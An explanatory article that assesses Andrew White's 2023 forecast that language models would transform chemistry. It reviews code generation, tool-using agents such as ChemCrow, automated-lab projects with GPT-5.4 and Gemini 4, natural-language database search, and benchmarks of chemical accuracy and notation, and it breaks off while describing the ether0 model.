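# Andrew White's "The future of chemistry is language" (2023)

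## What did White claim, and on what grounds?

"The future of chemistry is language" is a two-page commentary by Andrew White, then an associate professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester. *Nature Reviews Chemistry* published it in May 2023 and included it in the July issue. White argued that large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, would change how chemists use software, draw on the literature and plan experiments. This account relies on *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era* (2023), a University of Rochester news item by Luke Auburn that quotes the commentary, and on later papers that cite the commentary, rather than on the commentary itself.

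### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, or fragment of text, which enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the tokens so far, adds one of them to the text, and repeats.

That procedure doesn't require English. Chemists can write a molecule's structure as a line of characters in a notation called SMILES. Ethanol, for example, is CCO, meaning two carbons and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left implicit. A model can learn to translate the SMILES of a reaction's starting materials into the SMILES of its product, much as another model translates English into French. Ramos, Collison and White (2024) describe reaction prediction this way in *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry*.

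The procedure also has no built-in check on truth, and LLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent output that is false or invented. White was writing before reasoning models arrived in late 2024. These are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering, which gives them a chance to catch their own mistakes.

In this field, a tool is a program, database or instrument that an LLM can call and read results from. An agent is an LLM that chooses and calls tools in a loop until a task is done. A natural-language interface lets someone operate software or instruments with ordinary sentences instead of code or forms.

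### From a voice-controlled viewer to GPT-4

White's group at Rochester used experiments, molecular simulations and machine learning to design new materials, and White had written a textbook, *Deep Learning for Molecules and Materials* (2021). The 2023 article grew out of a side project in May 2021, when White and Glen Hocky, a chemist at New York University, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to add voice control to VMD, a program for displaying molecules. GPT-3 learned the commands for tasks such as drawing a protein or selecting particular atoms from about a dozen examples. It also handled loosely worded requests, like "wait, actually change that to be ribbons". The project took them a few hours.

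That summer OpenAI introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 tuned to write code, and Hocky and White described what it could do for chemists in *Natural Language Processing Models That Automate Programming Will Transform Chemistry Research* (2021). Their central example is a one-line request for the dissociation curve of hydrogen, H2, using PySCF, a quantum chemistry library. A dissociation curve plots a molecule's energy against the distance between its atoms. The energy is lowest at the normal bond length and rises as the atoms move apart. To compute the curve, a program must define the molecule, choose an approximation for how its electrons behave, and solve for the energy at many distances. Codex wrote correct code for all of these steps and added a plot that the request had not mentioned.

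Codex had chosen Hartree–Fock, a crude method in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others, and a very small set of mathematical functions for describing the electrons. Hocky and White expected some readers to scoff at this, so they added an instruction to "use the most accurate method", and Codex switched to CCSD(T), a much more demanding calculation, with a large set of functions. Repeating the original prompt could change the method, the labels or the range of distances, because the prompt specified none of them.

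Hocky and White's argument was mostly about how researchers spend their time. Ready-made packages let a student do in minutes what might have filled a large part of a PhD ten years earlier, but much of the time saved on coding now went into learning the packages through manuals, tutorials and trial and error. A model that turns a sentence into working code removes that step. Hocky and White did not think this would make computational chemists redundant. They wrote that better tools had always widened the range of problems one scientist or team could take on.

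White's argument did not depend on the language model being good at chemistry, and at the time the model was not. Hocky and White found that the large models of the day could write plausible chemical prose but failed simple questions about well-known trends. After three worked examples, GPT-3 could pick out the chemical names in a new sentence, a task that had once been hard even with thousands of examples. But it failed to identify THF as short for tetrahydrofuran and did not label water as a chemical.

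In the preprint, Hocky and White also acknowledged weaknesses in the code. They cited figures from Codex's developers showing that it solved standard programming problems about 30% of the time on a single try and more than half the time over several. In their own use, it failed mostly on complicated requests with little detail, and breaking the request into pieces usually helped. They also worried that chemists who did not check generated code could damage trust in published results, and that the models would push everyone towards Python and a few popular packages.

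At least one journal editor was unconvinced by an earlier paper by Hocky and White. Their *Looking back and to the future after four-plus years of language* (2026) opens with the editor's reply of 18 August 2021. The editor wrote that "the benefits for chemists and chemistry specifically are not sufficiently clear" and doubted that the subject would reach a broad readership at that time. This looks shortsighted now, though the evidence was a set of successful examples that Hocky and White, both enthusiasts, had picked themselves. *Digital Discovery*, a Royal Society of Chemistry journal, published the paper in February 2022.

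A more careful test followed in July 2022. Hocky, White and colleagues turned chemistry questions into small programming tasks, such as completing a function that calculates a gas's pressure from its volume, temperature and amount. Codex got most of them mostly right, as long as the researchers worded the request carefully. By then Hocky and White had spent a lot of time rephrasing prompts, and had even tried adding lines such as "I am an expert chemist and programmer". The article's claim about clear writing as a technical skill probably comes from that experience.

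White had access to early versions of GPT-4 from September 2022, about six months before the public, as a member of OpenAI's red team, a group hired to find out before release what harm the model could do. This early access is the best reason to take White's forecast seriously, since few chemists had spent as long with the model. But outsiders could not check White's impressions during those months. OpenAI also paid White for the work, according to the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here*, and the forecast favoured OpenAI's product.

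White made part of the article's argument publicly two months before it appeared. Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023) gathered scientists' reactions to GPT-4's release. In a passage from the story that a forum user, Scott, reposted, White predicts "a huge infrastructure change in science" and likens it to the arrival of the internet. White expected researchers to start connecting papers, data programs, code libraries, computations and even robotic experiments, and thought the models could help with some tasks but would not replace scientists.

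### The five claims

The article's claims, as the University of Rochester reports them, come to five:

1. LLMs are "about to be stapled to every tool in chemistry".
2. LLMs will change how chemists connect their data, programs and literature, and how they plan experiments.
3. Like the internet, LLMs are a foundational technology, and they will speed up how fast chemists learn and use computational tools.
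4. Clear communication in natural language is about to be "the most valuable technical skill" in chemistry.
5. To realise this potential, the field must first overcome certain problems, hallucination among them.

White's own words support the claims about stapling, speed and skill. The claim about connecting and planning is the university's paraphrase, and it depends on the right guardrails being in place. The point about hallucination is also a paraphrase. White hedged the whole forecast, writing that "it will take time to see where LLMs will fit". In Chemistry World's *Five ways that chemists can use GPT-4 and other generative AI tools*, White expects chemists who use the models to get "some small advantages" and to do things with less effort, which is a much more modest prediction than a new internet.

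In the quoted passages, White supports his claim with two observations about 2023. LLMs were already inside most modern tools for planning chemical syntheses, and they had begun to help explain the properties of molecules. The first observation seems to conflict with a 2026 article in which Hocky and White write that LLMs are only starting to show promise in chemical synthesis and that, as far as they know, chemists have not widely adopted them there. The likeliest explanation is that "LLM" has different meanings in the two statements. Researchers had been applying transformers, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, to molecules since 2018, and a network that translates between SMILES strings is a language model in a broad sense, though people cannot converse with it. If the synthesis planners of 2023 contained models of that sort, they are weak evidence that general-purpose chatbots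 would soon be attached to everything else.

A separate ground for the title is that chemists have for centuries preferred language for describing and sharing their results and procedures, an observation for which Ramos and colleagues, White among them, cite the article. If most of what chemists know is written in prose, a machine that can process prose can use information that was never recorded in a database.

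Better support came from a hackathon in which teams from 22 institutions had a day and a half to build something useful with an LLM. Jablonka, Ai and colleagues, including White, described the results in *14 Examples of How LLMs Can Transform Materials Science and Chemistry* (June 2023). Scientific programs each require input in their own rigid format, so researchers keep writing "glue code" to pass results from one program to the next, and chemistry is full of details like "stir gently" that don't fit in a table. Jablonka and colleagues suggest that natural language might serve as a universal glue instead. One team gave a model just 300 examples and had it turn free-text descriptions of reactions into structured records, which captured 93% of the components.

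In every project, the team supplied the chemistry, either in the prompt or through further training, and used the LLM for its general ability to handle language and instructions, not for its own knowledge of chemistry. That was sensible, judging by a benchmark first posted in the same month as White's article. In *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested five models on eight tasks. GPT-4 did best overall and was good at describing molecules in words. But no model exceeded 8% when translating between chemical names and notations, and GPT-4 fell far behind Chemformer, a specialised model, at predicting the products of reactions. Guo and colleagues attributed much of this to poor handling of SMILES. The weakness of 2023's general models in chemistry's own written notation is awkward for a slogan about language, but much less so for the stapling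 claim, because an LLM attached to a reaction predictor does not have to predict reactions.

### Which claims could turn out wrong?

White's stapling claim can fairly be read as a prediction that most of the programs, databases and instruments chemists commonly use would soon come with an LLM attached. White surely did not mean every tool, since a single one without an LLM would refute that. The prediction can be checked by counting tools, although White set no date. It concerns what vendors supply, so it could come true even if chemists ignored the LLMs.

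The claim about connecting and planning is the vaguest of the five. Almost any adoption would count as a "change", so the claim could hardly turn out false. Testing it requires narrower questions, such as whether an LLM can plan an experiment that works in the laboratory and whether chemists let LLMs plan their experiments.

The speed claim is better because it has a direction, and researchers could test it by timing chemists as they learn an unfamiliar package with and without an LLM. But it doesn't specify how large the effect would be. The comparison with the internet suggests an enormous effect, but a saving of ten minutes a week would also fit the wording.

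White's riskiest claim was about skill. By calling clear writing "most valuable", White ranked it above programming, statistics and bench skill, and employers' behaviour or chemists' measured performance could show that ranking to be false. Careful wording mattered so much in 2021 and 2022 because the models were bad at inferring what people meant. If they got better at it, as White had good reason to expect, clear writing might matter less. One can reply that even a better model can't resolve a vague request. The request for the hydrogen curve, for example, left the method open, and no model could have determined which one the chemist wanted. But then the valuable skill is knowing what to ask for, which is closer to knowing chemistry than to writing well.

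White's claim about hallucination sets a condition for LLMs to spread through chemistry. If they spread while still inventing things, because chemists learned to check the output or because tools did the exact work, White would have been right about the spread but wrong that hallucination had to be fixed first.

Later authors have mostly cited the article as an example of high expectations for LLMs in chemistry. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) quote its title this way in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, the paper that introduced the ChemBench test, with "some voices even suggesting" it. They attribute the optimism to a growing number of reports on predicting properties, optimising reactions and extracting data, but point out that there was little systematic evidence of how LLMs compare with expert chemists. Several of the same researchers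 cite White again in *ChemPile* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025), the paper on their training dataset, to support the claim that such models hold promise for chemistry. A few sentences later, they call the models' performance "often brittle".

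## Can a language model plan and run chemistry by calling tools?

In April 2023, a month before White's article appeared, White and collaborators in Switzerland posted *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes ChemCrow, a small working version of what White's article predicted. ChemCrow is an agent that connects GPT-4 to 18 tools, from literature search to a laboratory robot. It is old by the standards of late 2026, but later systems have kept its basic design, and its evaluation exposed problems that remain.

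### How ChemCrow made an insect repellent

GPT-4 receives the user's request and a list of tools, with a plain-English description of what each tool does and what input it takes. It must then respond in a fixed format. It writes where the task stands and what to do next under "Thought", names a tool under "Action", and gives the tool's input under "Action Input". The program then pauses GPT-4, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text after the word "Observation". GPT-4 continues with a new Thought, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer. Since GPT-4 learns about a tool from its description, adding another takes little more than writing a paragraph about it. One tool lets GPT-4 ask the user a question in the same way that it queries a database.

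One request was "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent". It names no compound, so the agent searched for one and chose DEET, the active ingredient in many mosquito sprays. A tool called Name2SMILES looked up the name in chemical databases and returned the structure as a SMILES string, which for DEET can be CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1. The agent passed the structure to ReactionPlanner, which runs IBM's reaction models. These models work backwards from a product to possible starting materials, search for longer routes when one step isn't enough, and turn the chosen route into instructions for a robot, including solvents and conditions. DEET needed only one step, a reaction between diethylamine and 3-methylbenzoyl chloride.

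The robot can't always run the predicted instructions. RoboRXN, IBM's remotely operated synthesis laboratory, checks each procedure before running it and may reject one with an error such as "not enough solvent" or "invalid purify action". Normally a chemist would fix the procedure. ChemCrow's ReactionExecute tool instead uses a second loop, in which a language model reads the errors, edits the steps (by adding more solvent, for instance) and resubmits them until the platform accepts the procedure. The tool then prompts the user for permission to start.

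This loop fixes the instructions but not the chemistry, so a procedure with enough solvent can still yield no product. ReactionExecute also reports only that the run has started, so the agent could not tell from its output whether the synthesis had worked. Mass spectrometry confirmed the synthesis by detecting a molecule with DEET's mass in a sample of the product.

ChemCrow also used RoboRXN to make three thiourea organocatalysts, which are small, metal-free organic molecules that speed up reactions. All four syntheses gave the intended compound, but they were very easy. Each joined two starting materials in a single step to make a compound chemists already knew. Bran and colleagues identified the products by mass and gave no yields with the procedures.

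People did more of the work in the search for a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light at particular wavelengths. Users told ChemCrow to train a machine-learning model on existing data and suggest a candidate that would absorb most strongly at 369 nanometres. The agent cleaned the data, trained the model and picked a molecule. Chemists then made it in two steps in ordinary flasks, and its absorption peaked at 336 nanometres. Bran and colleagues call this approximately the desired property, but 33 nanometres is a large miss for anyone who needs 369. Because the chemists made only one molecule, nobody can tell whether the agent chose better than a chemist with the same data would have.

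### Why the chemists and GPT-4 disagreed

To measure what the tools added, Bran and colleagues worked with expert chemists on 14 tasks, such as planning a synthesis of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin or explaining how a reaction works. They gave each task to ChemCrow and to plain GPT-4, prompted to act as an expert chemist. Four chemists then graded the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness. Bran and colleagues shuffled the answers and had ChemCrow's rewritten in the style of an ordinary assistant to keep the graders from guessing which system had written each one. A separate copy of GPT-4, told to mark like a teacher, graded the same answers.

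The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder tasks, but the GPT-4 marker gave plain GPT-4 higher grades on average. The plans for Takemoto's catalyst, one of the three catalysts that the robot made, show this disagreement most clearly. ChemCrow proposed a single step. Plain GPT-4 proposed six steps that did not lead to the catalyst and included unnecessary protecting groups (temporary caps on the reactive parts of a molecule). Its names for the intermediate molecules often did not match the reactions it described. The marker still gave plain GPT-4 the higher grade, because the answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

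According to Bran and colleagues, the grading model went by fluency and apparent completeness because it lacked the knowledge to detect the errors. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answer, which is a good reason to distrust its unaided grading of similar models' work. This doesn't rule out automated grading in general, since a grading model with ChemCrow's tools could have converted the names into structures and might have detected that they didn't fit.

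The chemists' evaluation also has weaknesses. It covered only fourteen tasks, and Bran and colleagues designed them to test the use of chemistry tools, which favours the system with access to them. They acknowledge that their selection of tasks may be biased. Plain GPT-4 did better on a few well-known molecules whose syntheses it had probably memorised, including DEET, the project's own showcase example.

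Bran and colleagues also ran one task five times to see whether the answers agreed. The task was to predict what happens when a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond reacts over a mild catalyst and over a stronger one. The reaction-prediction tool returned the right products every time. But in two of the five runs, GPT-4 misread the SMILES of the second product as containing a double bond and based a false explanation on it. An LLM can therefore still go wrong by misreading a tool's correct prediction. All five runs also described the first product as a "cis" alkene, although its double bond is at the end of a chain and so has no cis and trans forms. Bran and colleagues do not mention this error, so human readers can apparently miss mistakes in fluent chemical explanations too.

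### Other ways to divide the work

Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes at Carnegie Mellon University posted a similar system in the same month, and *Nature* published it in December 2023 under the name Coscientist. It also ran on GPT-4, but with fewer, more general tools: web search, a search of equipment manuals, a Python interpreter and a connection to laboratory hardware. ChemCrow used IBM's specialised models to plan syntheses, whereas Coscientist looked up reaction conditions online and wrote its own code for a robot that dispenses liquids. It carried out two standard carbon–carbon coupling reactions, with people moving the plates between machines.

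Researchers still use ChemCrow's approach, in which the LLM chooses the steps and specialised chemistry software carries them out. Google DeepMind used it in two add-ons released in November 2026 for Antigravity, Google's platform for agents. In *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity*, Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an agent to search for compounds and propose new ring-shaped drug candidates. In *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity*, Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues (2026) paired the Gemini model with established software that identifies molecules from the masses of their fragments.

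Researchers at Yale have instead split chemical knowledge among thousands of specialised models, each covering one area of chemistry. Their system, MOSAIC, writes detailed procedures for people to follow. According to dig.watch's *Yale researchers unveil AI platform for faster chemistry discovery*, the researchers used it to make more than 35 new compounds. This supports White's claim about planning without a robot, although the number of successes means little without the number of attempts.

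White also predicted that LLMs would connect data, programs and literature. Kosmos, a system described in a November 2025 preprint, tests that prediction. It comes from Edison Scientific, which White co-founded, and he co-wrote the preprint. The user supplies a dataset and an open-ended goal. For up to 12 hours, some agents analyse the data while others search the literature, and they share their findings through a structured record that the system keeps updating. In an average run, the system reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

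Independent scientists who checked statements in Kosmos's reports found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for those drawn from the literature, but only 58% for those that interpreted or combined the findings. This weakness matters because a chemist would rely on interpretation to choose the next experiment. Collaborators estimated that one run did the equivalent of six months of their own work, but this was only their impression. Kosmos also works only on data that someone has already collected.

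### GPT-5.4 and the low-yield reaction

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project that, unlike the earlier ones, asked a model to come up with a research idea and then test it in a laboratory. OpenAI connected GPT-5.4 to Molecule.one's Maria, a system that combines chemistry models with a laboratory that automatically runs thousands of tiny reactions. The goal was to improve one of several important types of reaction.

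The project's best result concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which chemists use to form the carbon–nitrogen bonds common in medicines. Yields have historically been low when one of the ingredients is a primary sulfonamide, a type of molecule that drug designers often want to use. GPT-5.4 identified this problem itself and suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO.

Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. A chemist running three reactions per working day would need about 13 years to do the same. TEMPO stood out among ten oxidants in the first round, and a much cheaper relative worked nearly as well in a follow-up. Under the best conditions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of ingredients. The yield rose for 11 of them and more than doubled for eight.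 This is a useful gain on a difficult reaction, though more than 60% of the combinations still yielded 30% or less.

Chemists were involved throughout the three months. In their prompts, they asked whether some general strategy could improve some class of reaction. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals in three phases, and after each phase chemists read the highest-ranked ones and guided the next. They chose the four proposals to test in the laboratory. They also corrected the experimental plans, chiefly by ruling out a solvent that they feared would react with some of the oxidants, and helped prepare reagents and supplies.

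It is debatable how much of the result came from good planning. OpenAI presents TEMPO as the model's surprising proposal for a better reaction. Molecule.one's project lead, sjastrzebski, has good reason to promote the result but gives a more modest account in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. GPT-5.4 initially rated TEMPO as unlikely to help and included it to learn how the reaction works. With fewer experiments available, the model would probably have given the test a low priority and missed the discovery. The same account calls some of the model's chemical reasoning unclear or simplistic. The plan was good mainly because it was broad enough to include TEMPO, even though the model hadn't predicted that it would work.

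Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint and considered the result new and worth sharing. They did not rerun the reaction, and OpenAI says the stronger test is whether independent laboratories can reproduce it. The laboratory confirmed two of the other three proposals and disproved one, so three of the four succeeded. The credit belongs partly to the chemists who picked those four from the model's shortlist. GPT-5.4 had ranked its own ideas, but given the problems with using GPT-4 to grade ChemCrow's answers, it was sensible to have chemists make the final choice.

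### Gemini 4 and the nitrogen that stayed put

In its next project, with Google DeepMind, Molecule.one looked for a new reaction instead of trying to improve an old one. The company advertises this in *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* as a discovery made "in just 31 days". The fullest account of those days is Сизов's *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

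On 2 October 2026 the team asked Gemini 4 Argon and Maria for ideas. They gave the sort of guidance a professor gives a graduate student, pointing to promising new reagents and asking for a one-pot procedure, in which everything happens in a single vessel. Three days later the system proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks are joined by a carbon–carbon bond. A shorter Russian-language report, *Искусственный интеллект ускоряет научные открытия*, says that people set this task. Сизов, who quotes the preprint, credits the AI with the idea, and that version is more likely to be right.

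Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots ran the experiments two days later, and the analysis took Maria another six days. The results were poor, because the reactions produced some promising intermediates but the nitrogen was still there. Chemists ran further tests and traced the problem to two incompatible ingredients that were present in almost all 384 experiments. Neither the people nor the AI had noticed the incompatibility in advance.

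The one experiment that had worked lacked the troublesome ingredient. After a few experiments of their own, the chemists told the system to replace that ingredient and vary the other conditions. In the next batch, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and in a late test of the one-pot version, six out of seven did. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials. The trade-press report *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* adds that most of the products have no exact match in two large commercial catalogues of compounds. That test is easy to pass, since a slight variant of a catalogued molecule would also count as absent.

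The AI supplied the idea and most of the experimental design, but people worked out why the first attempt failed, which was arguably the hardest thinking in the project. The team also reported that the AI hallucinated when interpreting papers it cited.

### Where the time goes

In their retrospective of March 2026, Hocky and White judged that automated laboratory research was still limited to a few examples. The two later projects with Maria are more ambitious than anything from 2023, but they add only two examples, and both depend on Molecule.one's laboratory, which is unusual. The company reports in *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) that it runs 12,000 reactions a week, after three years of building the capacity to generate that much data. A chemist with an ordinary fume hood could have asked GPT-5.4 for the same list of proposals, but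 would have had to choose a handful to test and would probably have left out TEMPO.

Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, told TechCrunch that ordinary laboratory work is designed around people, and that automating one part tends to expose an adjacent bottleneck. The October project fits that description. It lasted a month, of which designing the 384 experiments took half an hour and the analysis took six days, and one incompatible ingredient spoiled nearly the whole first round. Faster planning would have saved very little time, whereas a chemist or model that spotted the incompatibility beforehand would have saved more than a week.

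## Has natural language become the way chemists use their tools?

Few chemists have access to a laboratory like Molecule.one's, but nearly all search databases, so databases are a good place to check White's prediction that LLMs would be attached to every tool in chemistry. Two of the most important are SciFinder, from CAS (a division of the American Chemical Society), and Elsevier's Reaxys. Both now accept questions in plain English.

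Elsevier launched its version, Reaxys AI Search, in July 2025. *Elsevier introduces Reaxys AI Search* (2025) describes it as a way to explore more than 121 million documents without building complex keyword searches. By February 2026 the ordinary search box accepted plain-language questions as well as keywords, according to the release notes, *AI-enhanced Quick Search and literature summarization* (2026). Chemists can still draw a structure, search by property or build a query field by field. Drawing is probably worth keeping, because anyone looking for every compound with a particular arrangement of rings can draw it faster and more exactly than they can describe it.

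CAS went further in April, when it announced CAS Newton, an agent inside SciFinder that answers questions from the company's curated records and keeps track of the conversation (CAS, 2026). A related product, CAS Connections, lets chemists reach the same data from Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft Copilot and several laboratory software packages. White imagined an LLM attached to each tool, but with CAS Connections a chemist can stay in a general chatbot and use the database as one of the tools attached to it.

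The evidence that chemists like these features comes from the vendors. CAS reports that 93% of testers of SciFinder's natural-language search said it made them more efficient, and that three out of four early users who responded rated Newton's answers as more trustworthy than those of other AI tools. Neither figure measures how many chemists now type a sentence instead of drawing a molecule.

Public evidence is much thinner for drawing programs and simulation packages. Chemists may not need vendors' help to set up simulations in natural language, because they can ask any general chatbot to write the input file. In their March 2026 retrospective, Hocky and White say they expect that nearly all computational and theoretical chemists use code-generating tools to some extent, but they did not measure this. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for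 Innovation and Competition, reports that about 26% of 6,215 researchers at two large German research organisations used AI tools at least daily and 22% never did. But the survey covered every field and every kind of AI tool, and it dates from June 2024. A survey asking chemists which programs they operate by writing sentences would settle much of the question, but nobody seems to have published one.

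### Hocky and White mark their own work

The retrospective is the closest thing to an evaluation of White's forecasts, with some large caveats. It covers the predictions in the 2021 preprint, not the 2023 article, and Hocky and White evaluate their own predictions. White is also head of science at FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds LLM tools for research, and declares shares in Edison Scientific, Pauling AI and Acellera, three companies that automate parts of scientific discovery.

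Hocky and White count six predictions as right: that LLMs would let research groups take on more, disrupt teaching, solve problems by using tools, push chemists towards Python, produce code that is sometimes wrong or inefficient, and lower barriers for people who don't speak English. Some of these judgements are generous. They concede that the narrowing towards Python "has not fully borne out yet", and they describe the prediction about tools as only implicit in the original.

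Three predictions were partly right: that LLMs would make scientists better programmers, that people would use them to build tools for reading the literature, and that open-source models would play a big role. Two were wrong. Prompt engineering did not become a vital skill, and cost did not hold back adoption, because competition made good models free much sooner than Hocky and White expected. They say they also did not foresee agents, reasoning models, models that handle images and sound, or the use of LLMs to predict molecular properties from examples.

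The first of the six bears on White's later claim that LLMs would speed up how fast chemists "learn and use computational tools". Hocky and White's evidence is that they and their peers have all found it extremely quick to turn an idea into a working prototype. Half of the researchers in the German survey said they used AI to work faster, but that doesn't show how much time they saved. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2025), a review since updated to September 2026, reports one measured saving. In a user study, a laboratory robot called ORGANA, which takes instructions in ordinary language, saved people an average of 80% of their time. The robot also did the physical work, so the saving can't all be attributed to the language interface.

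Chemists may also be using these tools without learning the skills behind them. Hocky and White had expected chemists to become better programmers by breaking problems down into prompts, but they now observe that people mostly copy and paste the model's code without thinking much about it. A method whose development White co-led raises the same issue. It uses a statistical technique called Bayesian optimisation to suggest which catalyst to try next, and presents each suggestion as a written procedure. In the University of Rochester's *Researchers use large language models to discover recipes for novel materials*, a doctoral student on the team says this lowers the technical barrier to using the technique. It does so partly by letting chemists use Bayesian optimisation without learning it.

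### Is clear writing the same skill as prompt engineering?

White wrote in 2023 that clear communication was about to become the most valuable technical skill in chemistry. Three years later, White and Hocky marked the prediction about prompt engineering as wrong. Chatbots let people correct a bad answer by asking again, and reasoning models are far less sensitive to phrasing. In July 2025, ChatGPT solved a biochemistry problem from a very vague description, which an earlier model had failed to do in White and Hocky's 2022 tests. If prompt engineering and clear communication are the same skill, White has withdrawn the 2023 claim about communication, the boldest in the article.

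Prompt engineering and clear communication overlap, but they aren't the same. Prompt engineering in the narrow sense means finding words that happen to work on a particular model. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*, found that replacing "image" with "diagram" or "photograph" could greatly change how well Google's Gemini Pro answered some questions. The change wouldn't have confused a human reader. Clear communication means giving the reader the information they need, which would still matter if the choice of synonym no longer affected a model's answers.

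Software can also take over some of the work of writing prompts. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same LLM estimated the polar surface area of molecules, a property that affects how drugs pass through membranes. Its typical error fell from 62.34 to 11.76 square ångströms after the researcher supplied extra information and used a program to optimise the prompts.

The German survey included a small test of how well researchers could describe something to an LLM. They saw a picture of a visual phenomenon and had to write a prompt that would get the LLM to identify it. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition counted a prompt as successful if at least one of ten attempts produced the right answer or a suggestion to upload the picture. Only 21% of the researchers succeeded, though those with training in prompting did much better. Many scientists therefore seem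 to lack the skill of describing something clearly to a machine. However, anyone with a model that accepts images could have uploaded the picture instead of describing it.

Hocky and White qualify their own "wrong" grade by saying that the way people word a question can still change the answer drastically, so they should consider what they have told the model and what they have left out. This advice fairly describes clear communication and supports a modest version of White's claim, though not the words "most valuable", because Hocky and White themselves say that spotting code that runs but uses a poor method takes deeper knowledge of the subject.

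### How accurate are the models?

White thought the field had to overcome hallucination before LLMs could realise their potential. In May 2025, Mirza and colleagues published the ChemBench test, the first broad comparison of LLMs with working chemists. People wrote 1,039 of its 2,788 questions by hand and generated the rest semi-automatically from sources such as chemical databases. At least two scientists besides the original author reviewed each question. Nineteen chemists answered a representative subset of 236 questions, using web search and drawing software for some of them.

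OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist, but the questions covered all of chemistry, which favours a model trained on text about all of it over a person who specialises. Exam-style questions also overstated the models' ability. On a sample from the question bank for a German certificate in handling restricted chemicals, GPT-4 got 71% right and the chemists 3%, yet the models did poorly on chemical safety overall.

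The models were often confident when they were wrong, and searching the literature did not fill the gaps in their factual knowledge. Mirza and colleagues tested PaperQA2, a literature agent that White helped develop, and concluded that many of the missing facts are in specialised databases, not papers. This is a good reason to connect LLMs to databases, as CAS and Elsevier have since done. But tools don't eliminate hallucination. ChemCrow sometimes misread a correct result, and Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent can also choose the wrong tool or combine individually correct steps in an order that doesn't work. Vendors and chemists still adopted LLMs widely before anyone had solved the problem White named.

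o1-preview correctly predicted the number of signals in a molecule's nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum 22% of the time, one of its worst results. The number depends on the molecule's symmetry, which is often easy to see in a drawing. The chemists had drawings, but the models had only SMILES strings.

### Changing the notation

In a SMILES string, atoms that are bonded to each other can be far apart. The ring in DEET, for example, is c1cccc(C)c1, where the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close it. A reader has to reconstruct the molecule from clues like this. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, May 2026) proposed a more explicit notation called MolJSON. It labels every atom and then lists the bonds, each as a pair of labels and a bond type. MolJSON is wordy, but the order of the atoms doesn't matter.

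Runcie and colleagues used 78,045 questions to compare MolJSON with five existing notations. They chose molecules that entered the PubChem database after GPT-5's release, so that the models were less likely to have seen them. They did not let the models call tools. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy with MolJSON, SMILES and IUPAC names, the systematic names that chemists use in print.

| Task | MolJSON | SMILES | IUPAC name |
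|---|---|---|---|
| Convert an IUPAC name into this notation | 71.0% | 43.7% | – |
| Read a molecule and count the bonds between two atoms | 98.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| Write a molecule that meets a set of constraints | 95.3% | 64.0% | 76.3% |

GPT-5 did best with MolJSON, even though nobody had trained it on that notation and it had presumably seen huge numbers of SMILES strings and IUPAC names in training. This suggests that some of what looks like ignorance of chemistry is difficulty with notation. The gap was widest for fused rings, which share a bond. GPT-5 wrote these correctly 92% of the time in MolJSON and 42% in SMILES.

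These results only partly support the claim in White's title. IUPAC names are the closest of the three to ordinary language, and they were the hardest for GPT-5 to read. But MolJSON is still text, and an LLM can use it without being modified.

The numbers have limitations. Runcie and colleagues ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. The test also left out stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, on which Alampara and colleagues had found the 2024 models barely better than chance. And a free program called OPSIN, which the researchers used to check the models' answers, converts names into structures by fixed rules, so chemists don't need an LLM to do it unaided. Runcie and colleagues' case for a better notation is strongest where no such program exists, for example when a model has to design a molecule or work out an unknown structure from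 several clues.

### ether0, White's own chemistry model

White and colleagues at FutureHouse had tried changing the model instead of the notation. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a fairly small model that reasons in English and answers in SMILES. The team started with a general model from Mistral and trained it on chemistry problems whose answers a program could check, such as proposing a molecule with a given formula, predicting the product of a reaction and making a molecule more soluble. The number of problems is given as 640,730 in the June 2025 preprint and 577,790 in the published abstract.

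For each problem, the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Narayanan and colleagues first trained seven specialist models this way, then used their correct answers to teach a single model, which they trained again on all the problems.

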